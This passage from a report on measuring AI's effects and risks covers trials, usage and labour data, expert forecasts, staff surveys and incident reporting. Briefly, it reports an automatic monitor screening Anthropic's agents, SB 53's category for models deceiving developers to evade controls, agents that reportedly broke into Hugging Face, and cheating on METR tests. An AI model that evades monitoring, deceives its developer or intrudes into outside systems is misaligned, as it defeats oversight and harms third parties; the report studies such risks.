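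The interviewees suggested that developers keep a fixed version of a model available for the length of a study. They also suggested that researchers offer an amnesty at the end, in which people in the control group can admit to using AI without losing their pay, so that researchers can exclude them from the analysis. Paskov and colleagues still advise against basing policy on any single trial, and want evidence from several studies with different designs.

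One of those designs would almost entirely avoid the recruitment problem. Companies often release a new product to some customers before others because they can't serve everybody at once. If the order depends on something unrelated to the customers' skill, such as which region gets the servers first, researchers can compare customers who have the product with those still waiting. Nobody has to agree to work without AI, and the data come from real users' ordinary use of the product.

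## Usage and economic data: what deployed systems show

Most data on ordinary use do not come from a staggered release of that kind, so access to the AI is not randomly assigned. Researchers have to estimate what people would have done without it, and often have to infer from indirect traces who used it at all. Their data come mainly from AI companies' records of customer use and of the companies' own research, and from official or academic statistics on firms and jobs.

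### What customers ask for

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people do with Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic (2026) uses conversations from its consumer website and requests through its API, which lets other companies' software use the model. There are too many conversations for people to read, and reading them would invade customers' privacy, so providers have a language model, usually one of their own, sort them by kind of work.

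In Anthropic's first report, from February 2025, 37.2% of queries were about "computer and mathematical" work. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) notes that this may reflect Claude's popularity among programmers. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a review for the Economic Innovation Group, reports that OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT found writing to be the most common work task. Each company has data only on its own customers, and neither group is a representative sample of all AI users.

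By January 2026, people were using Claude for over 3,000 different work tasks, and the ten most common made up 24% of the sampled conversations. Anthropic estimated that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. METR's time-horizon tests, which use a very different method, show the same pattern. But the success rate Anthropic measured on long tasks is probably too high, because customers who have learned that Claude fails at them will stop asking for them or split them up. The provider also usually has to judge success from the conversation alone, without knowing whether the answer turned out to be useful.

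These records leave out any use of other companies' models or of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. People with something to hide have a reason to use those models instead. Goldschlag adds that a private company can stop publishing its statistics whenever doing so no longer benefits the company.

### What laboratories record about their own research

If AI takes over much of the work of AI research, models could improve faster than people can learn to control them. It is therefore useful to track how much of that work AI already does, but only the laboratories have detailed records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a prototype index, published by Anthropic in September 2026, of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no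 human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and did none at AL5.

Anthropic's own models rated these levels from Slack messages and other internal records. The 26% is therefore right only if staff accurately described who did what and the models read the descriptions correctly. Part of the rise could come from the measurement if a newer model rated the August records or if staff had begun to write about their work differently. People could test this by rating a sample of the same records. Another company's model could also rate them, but Nogueira and colleagues found that errors overlapped a good deal between programs written by different models. A company that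 used one model to sort its customers' conversations, rate its research and grade its benchmarks would risk a common-cause failure in all three.

The scale can also make a gradual change look sudden. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, so at least 64% was at AL3, one level below "leads". A modest improvement in the next model could move much of that work up a level within a few months.

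Anthropic also monitors what its AI agents do. In August, about 30,000 of them were at work at any one time on its main internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An automatic monitor screened every action before the agent could carry it out and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in the month. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human. As with any indicator that rarely triggers, the low blocking rate is reassuring only if the monitor also stops dangerous actions that the company plants as a test.

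Laboratories use new models internally before they sell them, so records of internal use, unlike customer data, can contain warning signs about an unreleased model. But the laboratory decides what to publish, and it may have commercial reasons to make its models look more capable or better controlled than they are.

### More code does not mean as much more software

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's shared code. The company also reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

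Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what eight times the code implies about research. He assumed that a line of code was still as good and as concise as before 2025, and concluded from several economic models that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He says that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a staff poll in which the median estimate was about four times the output. The increase at one company is therefore eightfold, about fourfold or more than twofold, depending on the measure. Anthropic says that human review of the code has become the constraint.

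Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of such an increase reaches users. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, before and after they adopted AI tools. Besides lines of code, they counted commits (saved sets of changes), pull requests (changes that a developer submits for others to review) and releases (packaged versions that people can install). For developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work on their own, the estimated increases were:

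| Outcome | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Developers may adopt a tool just before a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI undetectably. They also ran the same analysis on two tools that do not use AI and found very small effects. Their data come mainly from public projects, and most developers had published no releases beforehand, so the estimate for releases depends on a minority of them.

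Demirer and colleagues then checked four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not risen in any. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users take time to find good ones. They say their data can't distinguish between the two.

They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human work. How easily one can replace the other is the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25, a low value. Suppose, for illustration, that the earlier output $X$ and human work $H$ have equal weight. The result is then

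$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

Starting from $X = H = 1$, doubling $X$ while $H$ stays the same raises $Y$ by 21%. Making $X$ infinite raises $Y$ by only 26%, because people still have to review the code, put it together and decide what to release.

Somebody who mistook lines of code for finished software would get a false alarm from these data. An alarm based on releases could come too late, because releases could grow slowly for years while AI became much better at writing code, and then jump once AI could also do the work that still needed humans.

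At some companies, AI is already taking over part of code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. To separate AI's effect from other changes at the company, the study compared developers before and after they began using AI with colleagues in the same months. Its main estimate of AI's effect was 1.46 times as many pull requests, but this is also uncertain because developers chose when to start. Two methods that compared adopters only with developers who had not yet started using AI estimated average increases of about 14% and 18%. Neither was clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues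 think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The company's chosen measure also did not capture a change in how people checked the code. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo merged changes more often, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues found that activity grew faster than human checking, but they did not measure what the extra code achieved, so they could not tell whether activity also grew faster than useful results.

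They checked whether developers were gaming the target, for instance by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61. The gains came when each developer started using AI, with little change when the company announced the target. They were much larger in projects begun since 2022 (about 44%) than in older ones (about 12%, which could be chance). This fits the slowdown that METR found among experienced programmers on large, mature projects, and the agreement carries some weight because the two methods have different weaknesses.

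Outsiders can measure some of the use of AI in coding without a company's help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organizations that develop AI and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. This is a minimum, because much AI-written code carries no mark. Human review was typically about 8 percentage points less common for these pull requests than for others, although the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

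### A new question that looked like a surge

The U.S. Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, using a sample of about 1.2 million firms, of which 10–15% reply when asked. Until October 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services", and the share that said yes had risen from about 4% in late 2023 to about 10%. In November it began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share rose immediately to 17%.

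The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains that the reported figure rose because the reworded question led firms to also count AI in marketing, administration and finance, not because use suddenly surged. The change in wording would have triggered an alarm set at 15%. The old question had misled people in the other direction, since several early papers took its low figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms.

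The new question has not settled how many firms use AI. European surveys ask about any use and list eight technologies, and the share of firms reporting any use is about five times the share using AI for production. Economists at the St. Louis Fed applied that ratio to the American figure for early 2025 and projected that 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose, twice what the new question found. A list of examples may remind people of uses that a general question does not. Goldschlag found estimates for 2025 ranging from 9% to 78%, with the highest coming from a survey of executives that also counted technologies such as robotics. Ramp, which manages business expenses, found that 48% of its customers had paid AI subscriptions in February 2026, but its customers are not typical firms.

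In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney and colleagues (2026) estimate that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Someone estimating how many workers a faulty model could affect needs the weighted figure.

Comparisons over time are safer when the question stays the same. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), under the new wording the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. This suggests that the number of firms using AI is growing slowly, but a firm counts once whether it uses a chatbot for one newsletter or agents for most of its programming. The company that He and colleagues studied would have counted as one AI user in the Census figures throughout the nine months in which its monthly spending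 on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer.

### Fewer jobs for young workers, and several explanations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for effects of AI on jobs by combining records from the payroll company ADP with ratings of each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how much of its work AI could do or assist with. In 2025 they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after they controlled for shocks that affected whole firms. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, puts the gap at 19%.

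The dispute is mostly about the cause. Goldschlag, who has co-written work that found little effect of AI on jobs, lists several studies that suggest other causes. Two of them, one using job advertisements and the other career profiles and unemployment claims, found that the decline in exposed jobs began before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If so, ChatGPT can't have started the decline, though AI could have deepened it later. Lambert and Schindler found that policies on working from home predicted the fall in early-career hiring more reliably than AI did. Other work found that young people without degrees were also struggling, which would suggest a weak job market for young people generally. In contrast, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms advertising for people to integrate AI into their work had cut junior hiring, though those firms may have had other reasons to do so.

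These researchers used several sources of data, so a fault in ADP's records would not affect all of their studies. But most of them use ratings of occupations to decide which jobs count as exposed. If the ratings are wrong, for example because they describe what a model could do in principle and not what employers use it for, several apparently separate studies could be wrong together. Ratings based on real conversations with chatbots would avoid that error but introduce the flaws of provider data.

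Official data are a weak check here because the government's monthly survey of more than 65,000 households is too small to track a group like programmers in their early twenties. Goldschlag recommends adding occupations to the Census Bureau's quarterly employment figures, which come from millions of unemployment-insurance records. That would provide a check largely independent of AI companies and payroll firms, though the figures appear with a lag of about nine months.

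### What these data can warn of, and when

Usage and economic data can reveal slow-developing dangers that short tests tend to miss, such as falling demand for a kind of worker or companies that stop reading the code they run. Because the data come from real use, they also partly address evaluation awareness, but only if someone examines how the model behaves with customers. A count of conversations by topic would not show that. The data would also miss an ability that a model hid from everyone, including its users.

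Rare dangers hardly affect these figures. If one customer among millions gets help with a weapon, no average changes noticeably. Providers also search their logs for individual cases of misuse, but the results are more like incident reports than statistics.

Customer and economic data also arrive late, and they contain no warning about unreleased models. A company has to release the model, people have to learn to use it, and the effects have to become large enough to measure. At the company with the doubling target, the full increase took ten months, although the developers had unlimited access to the tools. Publication adds a further delay of under a month for the Census Bureau's survey and about two years for its more detailed annual one.

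In the months after a release, economic statistics that show no change are about as uninformative as the absence of radar detections in the first minutes of the 1983 Soviet alarm. In the survey of executives that Goldschlag cites, about 90% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity over the past three years, but only about 40% expected no effect over the next three.

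## Expert judgement and staff surveys

Experts can estimate an effect before it is large enough to appear in any statistic, and they can consider dangers that nobody has a test for. Researchers often use structured elicitation to turn such opinions into an indicator. They choose whom to ask by a stated rule, ask everyone the same precise questions, combine the answers by a formula and score each person once they know the outcome.

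### How an expert panel works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Each month the Institute puts the same five or six questions to 339 experts from computer science, economics, AI companies and AI policy, 60 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts about world events) and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 a year and spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

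People who agree to answer differ from those who don't. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Another difference was that 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented groups, which hardly changed the main results, but weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

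For a quantity, each panelist gives a middle estimate and a lower and upper one, and the panel's forecast is usually the median of the middle estimates. A crowd's combined forecast tends to beat most of its members, but the usual explanation assumes that their errors are independent. Suppose that each expert's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of the average of $n$ experts then has variance

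$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average of 339 experts is only about as accurate as the average of 5 independent ones. Nobody knows the real correlation, but LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave very similar forecasts. Either their fields matter little for these questions or they rely on much the same information.

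The Institute also awards prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules under which people do best by reporting what they believe. The simplest is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability, $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a score of 0.21 if they say 30%, and 0.25 if they say 10%.

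A flaw in a question affects every answer. For one question, the Institute told panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours, a figure from an early draft of an economics paper. The revised paper gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, which is nine times the figure the panelists saw and about four times the revised one. If the experts anchored on the 2%, their forecast would be too low, and adding more experts would not have helped.

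Another question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected after readers objected. A panelist who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will.

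Some questions can be scored only by asking the panel again. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, a system must beat 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation. If most panelists do come to agree, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panelists are predicting their colleagues' opinions, so a mistake that most of the panel shares would not lower their scores.

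The panel's main advantage over earlier surveys is that it questions the same people repeatedly. A survey of AI researchers published in 2018 gave a median date for AGI of 2061, and one from 2023 gave 2047. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), it is still unclear whether researchers learned from recent progress or kept to an old habit of placing AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead. A change in respondents could also produce such a shift.

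Because LEAP surveys the same panelists more than once, it can rule out a change in who responded as the cause of a shift in forecasts. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, panelists who took part both times raised their forecasts of AI's importance in 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

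### Forecasts of test scores have been too low

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

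The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader commented under the Institute's post that the set contained only 15, so the model had solved 5, while the forecast for 2026 amounted to about 2. Earlier, the best four models had each solved one problem, though not all the same one. With 5 of 15 solved, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The question also counts the highest score, so one lucky result is enough to exceed a forecast.

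But the panel's other forecasts of test scores suggest more than luck was involved. The Institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. In spring 2026, it asked the panel to forecast the length of software tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the rise the experts expected by December had happened by early May.

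The largest error was in biology. In a study the Forecasting Research Institute released in 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the median answer as after 2030. OpenAI's o3 reached this level within months of the survey, according to the Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

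SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that models had already begun to beat individual virologists on the test in February 2024, although a whole team is harder to beat. The researchers compared the models with teams only after collecting the forecasts, so the experts did not have that result when they made them.

That timing matters because the median expert also put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Anyone who had planned safeguards around these answers would have expected at least five more years before the risk rose.

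### What forecasters expected of the biology trial

When experts predicted what AI would do for beginners in a laboratory, they erred in the opposite direction. Before Active Site's trial had results, the Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of the novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the median forecasts with the outcome:

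| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The groups were so small that none of the differences between them was statistically significant, but their order stayed the same in more than 75% of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues drew from the answers.

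The virologists' largest error was expecting 30% of novices to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the real share. They may have overestimated novices because people who do a procedure daily forget how hard it is to learn. Judging by the group medians, they expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, whereas the superforecasters expected AI to double it. The superforecasters' estimates were closest to the real success rates both with and without AI, mainly because they expected most novices to fail.

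After learning the results, 65 of the 77 answered again. On the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together.

By then the forecasters had seen the trial and one another's predictions, so their closer agreement is not evidence from 65 independent judges. The trial was also too small to rule out a real effect. If it missed one, the forecasters who lowered their estimates because of it made the same mistake. Treating the trial and the revised forecasts as two separate reassurances counts part of the evidence twice.

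### Are experts a separate source?

Many of these forecasts depend on benchmarks. Some predict a benchmark score, so any flaw in the benchmark is also a flaw in what the experts are predicting. LEAP asked about FrontierMath in 2025, before Epoch AI corrected its faulty problems, so the scores available to panelists were too low. Forecasts of METR's time horizon have a similar problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended so heavily on how METR treated cheating that a forecast of it could be nearly right by one method and far too low by another.

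Other forecasts are about the real world but use benchmarks as evidence. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, concluded that the risk from AI in biology was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmark results alone. This was a mild common-cause failure, in which high virology scores gave a false alarm and the experts partly repeated it.

The counterargument is that experts also know what the tests leave out, and the forecasters did discount the virology scores. Although o3 had already beaten most expert virologists on the test, the median forecaster expected nearly three quarters of the novices who had AI to fail. This discount was in the right direction but too small.

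Experts can also estimate what a test result implies about harm, which requires judging who would want to cause an outbreak and what else would stop them. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median risk estimate only roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. In a similar pilot by METR (2025) and the Institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up if tests of AI research ability gave various results.

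Not all of LEAP's questions concern tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, losses from cybercrime and democratic backsliding. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks such a panel may be the most flexible forecasting tool available, because people explain their reasoning and others can later check who was right.

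Expert judgements are hardest to check on the questions where they depend least on tests. If one expert puts the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, the chance of fifty years without one is 86% by the first estimate and 47% by the second. Fifty such years would therefore favour the lower estimate by less than two to one. Questions about benchmark results can be scored within months, which makes them attractive to anyone who wants to find out quickly which experts are accurate.

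Murphy and colleagues hope to learn whether people who are accurate in the short run also have distinctive views about the long run. The biology forecasts are weak early evidence that the difference may be slight. The 15 people who best predicted the trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone, and opinions varied widely in both groups.

Conditional estimates also need caution. In the 2025 study, the median expert said that the risk would rise fivefold if AI matched the best virologists. AI did so, but the 77 forecasters the Institute surveyed afterwards still gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak. This is not a clean test, because the panels and definitions differ and some forecasters may have counted on new safeguards. Still, a company that sets a threshold because experts said it would matter may find that experts are less alarmed once a model crosses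 it.

Expert judgement is therefore partly independent of benchmarks, and the degree depends on what researchers ask and when. Keeping test results from experts would make their errors more independent, but the virology forecasts suggest that experts without a relevant result can be very wrong. An easier precaution is to record their estimates before a result is published, as the Institute did with the trial, so that those estimates can still serve as a second opinion after everyone has read the result.

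Methods that improve a group's forecasts can also make its members' judgements less independent. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. This spreads persuasive mistakes as well as good arguments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions a newer version that uses generative AI to help the group reach consensus. If a group used it to judge the dangers of AI, a flaw in the model could affect both the AI being assessed and the group's assessment of it.

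### Asking staff how much AI helps them

People who use AI at work offer a different kind of expertise because they can report on their own experience. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked about speed and value separately because AI changes which tasks people choose to do.

Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The same week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, a nearly fourfold gain in speed. If the website hardly matters, the week's work is worth little more than before.

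The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Two of the value questions should have had nearly the same answers but did not, which suggests that people find it hard to imagine their work without AI.

These figures are doubtful. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have had unusual views or a particular interest in the subject. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. It found public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

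METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They know about METR's 2025 trial, in which programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. METR weakly favours the view that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but they may instead have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. If the trial influenced their answers, those answers do not independently support its findings.

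The trial allows a rough check on the survey. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Programmers in the trial believed at about that time that AI had increased their speed by close to the same factor, but it had reduced their speed to about 0.84 times what it was without AI. If people overstated their gains by the same proportion in 2026, a reported doubling would be a real gain of about 1.3 times. Nobody has shown that the proportion stayed the same, and the two groups did different work.

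A constant exaggeration would matter less to someone tracking only the trend. Respondents put their gain at 1.3 times in 2025 and 2 times in 2026, and expected 2.5 times in 2027. But they gave all three figures in one sitting, so the rise from 2025 depends on their memory of that year, which may be unreliable. METR wants to question the same people again, which would produce a series of estimates made at different times.

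Surveys avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, because respondents don't have to give up AI. METR also tried to measure how reluctant people are to give it up. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR regards this as weak evidence, partly because the employer gets most of the benefit of an employee's extra output. METR suggests actually removing access for a month from some randomly chosen respondents, which would bring back some of the difficulties of a trial.

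AI companies also survey their own staff and report the results in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Staff may have used an unreleased model on real work for weeks, which no outside expert has done. But the surveys have been small. According to METR, those in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, and the one for Mythos was a Slack poll of 130 people. If none of 18 randomly chosen employees reported a threefold gain, the share of all employees who would report one could still be as high as 15%.

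METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents also count time saved on tasks they would not have done without AI, which would inflate their answers. It recommends asking about value, and surveying managers or people who study productivity rather than the staff who do the work. Managers can compare several people's output, but they work for the same company and have probably seen the same internal test scores. Staff who know that a high answer could delay a release may also answer cautiously, so a company would learn more by surveying them before telling them how it will use the results.

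## Incident reports: harm that has already happened

Because incident reports start from actual events, they can reveal dangers that nobody had thought to cover in a survey question or benchmark task. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), Sean McGregor, who began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, mentions a recognition system that mistook the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a car's licence plate. Hardly any test writer would have thought to check for that error. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count finding new risks among the main uses of incident reports. They also want the reports to cover near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not.

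The drawback of incident reports is that an event has to get through several stages before it becomes data. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognize that AI played a part, a record has to survive, the record has to reach someone who will report it, a database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit that database's definition. As a hypothetical example, if 60% of the incidents that reached each stage got through it, fewer than 5% would get through all six.

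### Databases built from the news

Most public data on AI incidents come from the press. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what counts as an incident. By mid-2026 the database held about 1,460 incidents, and 84% of all submissions had come from 123 named contributors, most of whom submit what they happen to read.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that needs far less human work. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The OECD does not verify the articles. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues compared the two.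 Some are duplicates, because an article that appears more than four days after the event is likely to become a new entry.

A third resource, the AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to classify 1,600 entries from the AI Incident Database by cause and severity, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*. It adds no incidents of its own, so citing all three resources gives at most two sources, and Mengesha and colleagues think those two probably draw on much the same news.

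Journalists cover some kinds of harm more than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, finds that incident reporting favours sudden and alarming events. Dependence on a chatbot builds up over months and rarely produces a single event to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examines 1,901 incidents, finds that incident databases over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world.

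A rising count is also hard to interpret. TIME reports that AI incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but attributes part of the rise to increased media coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes an opposite bias. As AI becomes routine, individual failures become less newsworthy, so journalists may report a smaller share of them each year. The paper suggests that this under-reporting is much the larger bias.

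Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these effects for one harm. They asked how many conversations involved a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users seeking support. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the subject, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

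They then estimated the real totals from OpenAI's figures and the number of people using chatbots, and got about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. These totals are rough and may be much too high, because OpenAI measured how often its models replied badly in "challenging" conversations, and the researchers applied those rates to all conversations on the subject, including those with other companies' chatbots. Even a total a thousand times smaller would be in the thousands, compared with three in the cleaned-up monitor.

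The same estimates show why the number of incidents alone isn't enough to judge whether a system is becoming more dangerous. The number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, while the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. More people got a harmful reply, although the average conversation had become safer. Mengesha and colleagues gave this reading a probability of only 59%, because the inputs are so uncertain. They could make the estimate only because OpenAI had published its figures. By May 2026, Google had not released the same data for Gemini.

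### What companies disclose

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect comprehensive data on incidents involving their own systems, whereas public databases hold only what somebody has published or volunteered. Some companies publish threat reports about misuse they have caught. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic published one on an espionage campaign that it described as orchestrated by AI.

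Like a provider's usage data, a threat report leaves out misuse of open-weight models. It also leaves out any misuse the company failed to notice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that the number of reported cases depends on how much a company spends on detection, and that the reporting criteria may change. A company that doubled its investigation team might report twice as many cases with no change in misuse.

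McGregor thinks companies share so little mainly for legal reasons. People suing a company can demand to see its written records of harm. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting on the result. Companies therefore probably have the strongest reason to stay quiet about the incidents that did the most harm.

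### What the law requires

Under California's SB 53, developers of frontier models have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a guide by the legal research institute LawAI, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to fall under the law in January 2026.

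Few events qualify as critical safety incidents under SB 53. Three of the four categories require deaths, injuries or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, LawAI concluded that the first three categories did not apply and that the fourth was doubtful. The state said the case did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Anyone relying on SB 53 reports would have missed the break-in.

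State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the case. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked California in August to require monitoring for serious incidents while a model is still in training or evaluation. By October, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted companies to report cases in which a model gets around its safeguards or exceeds its authority, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026).

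Outsiders learn little from the reports that companies do file under SB 53. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum post, explains that the reports are exempt from public-records requests and that the state publishes only an anonymized yearly summary. The reports therefore work as a warning indicator almost only for California officials.

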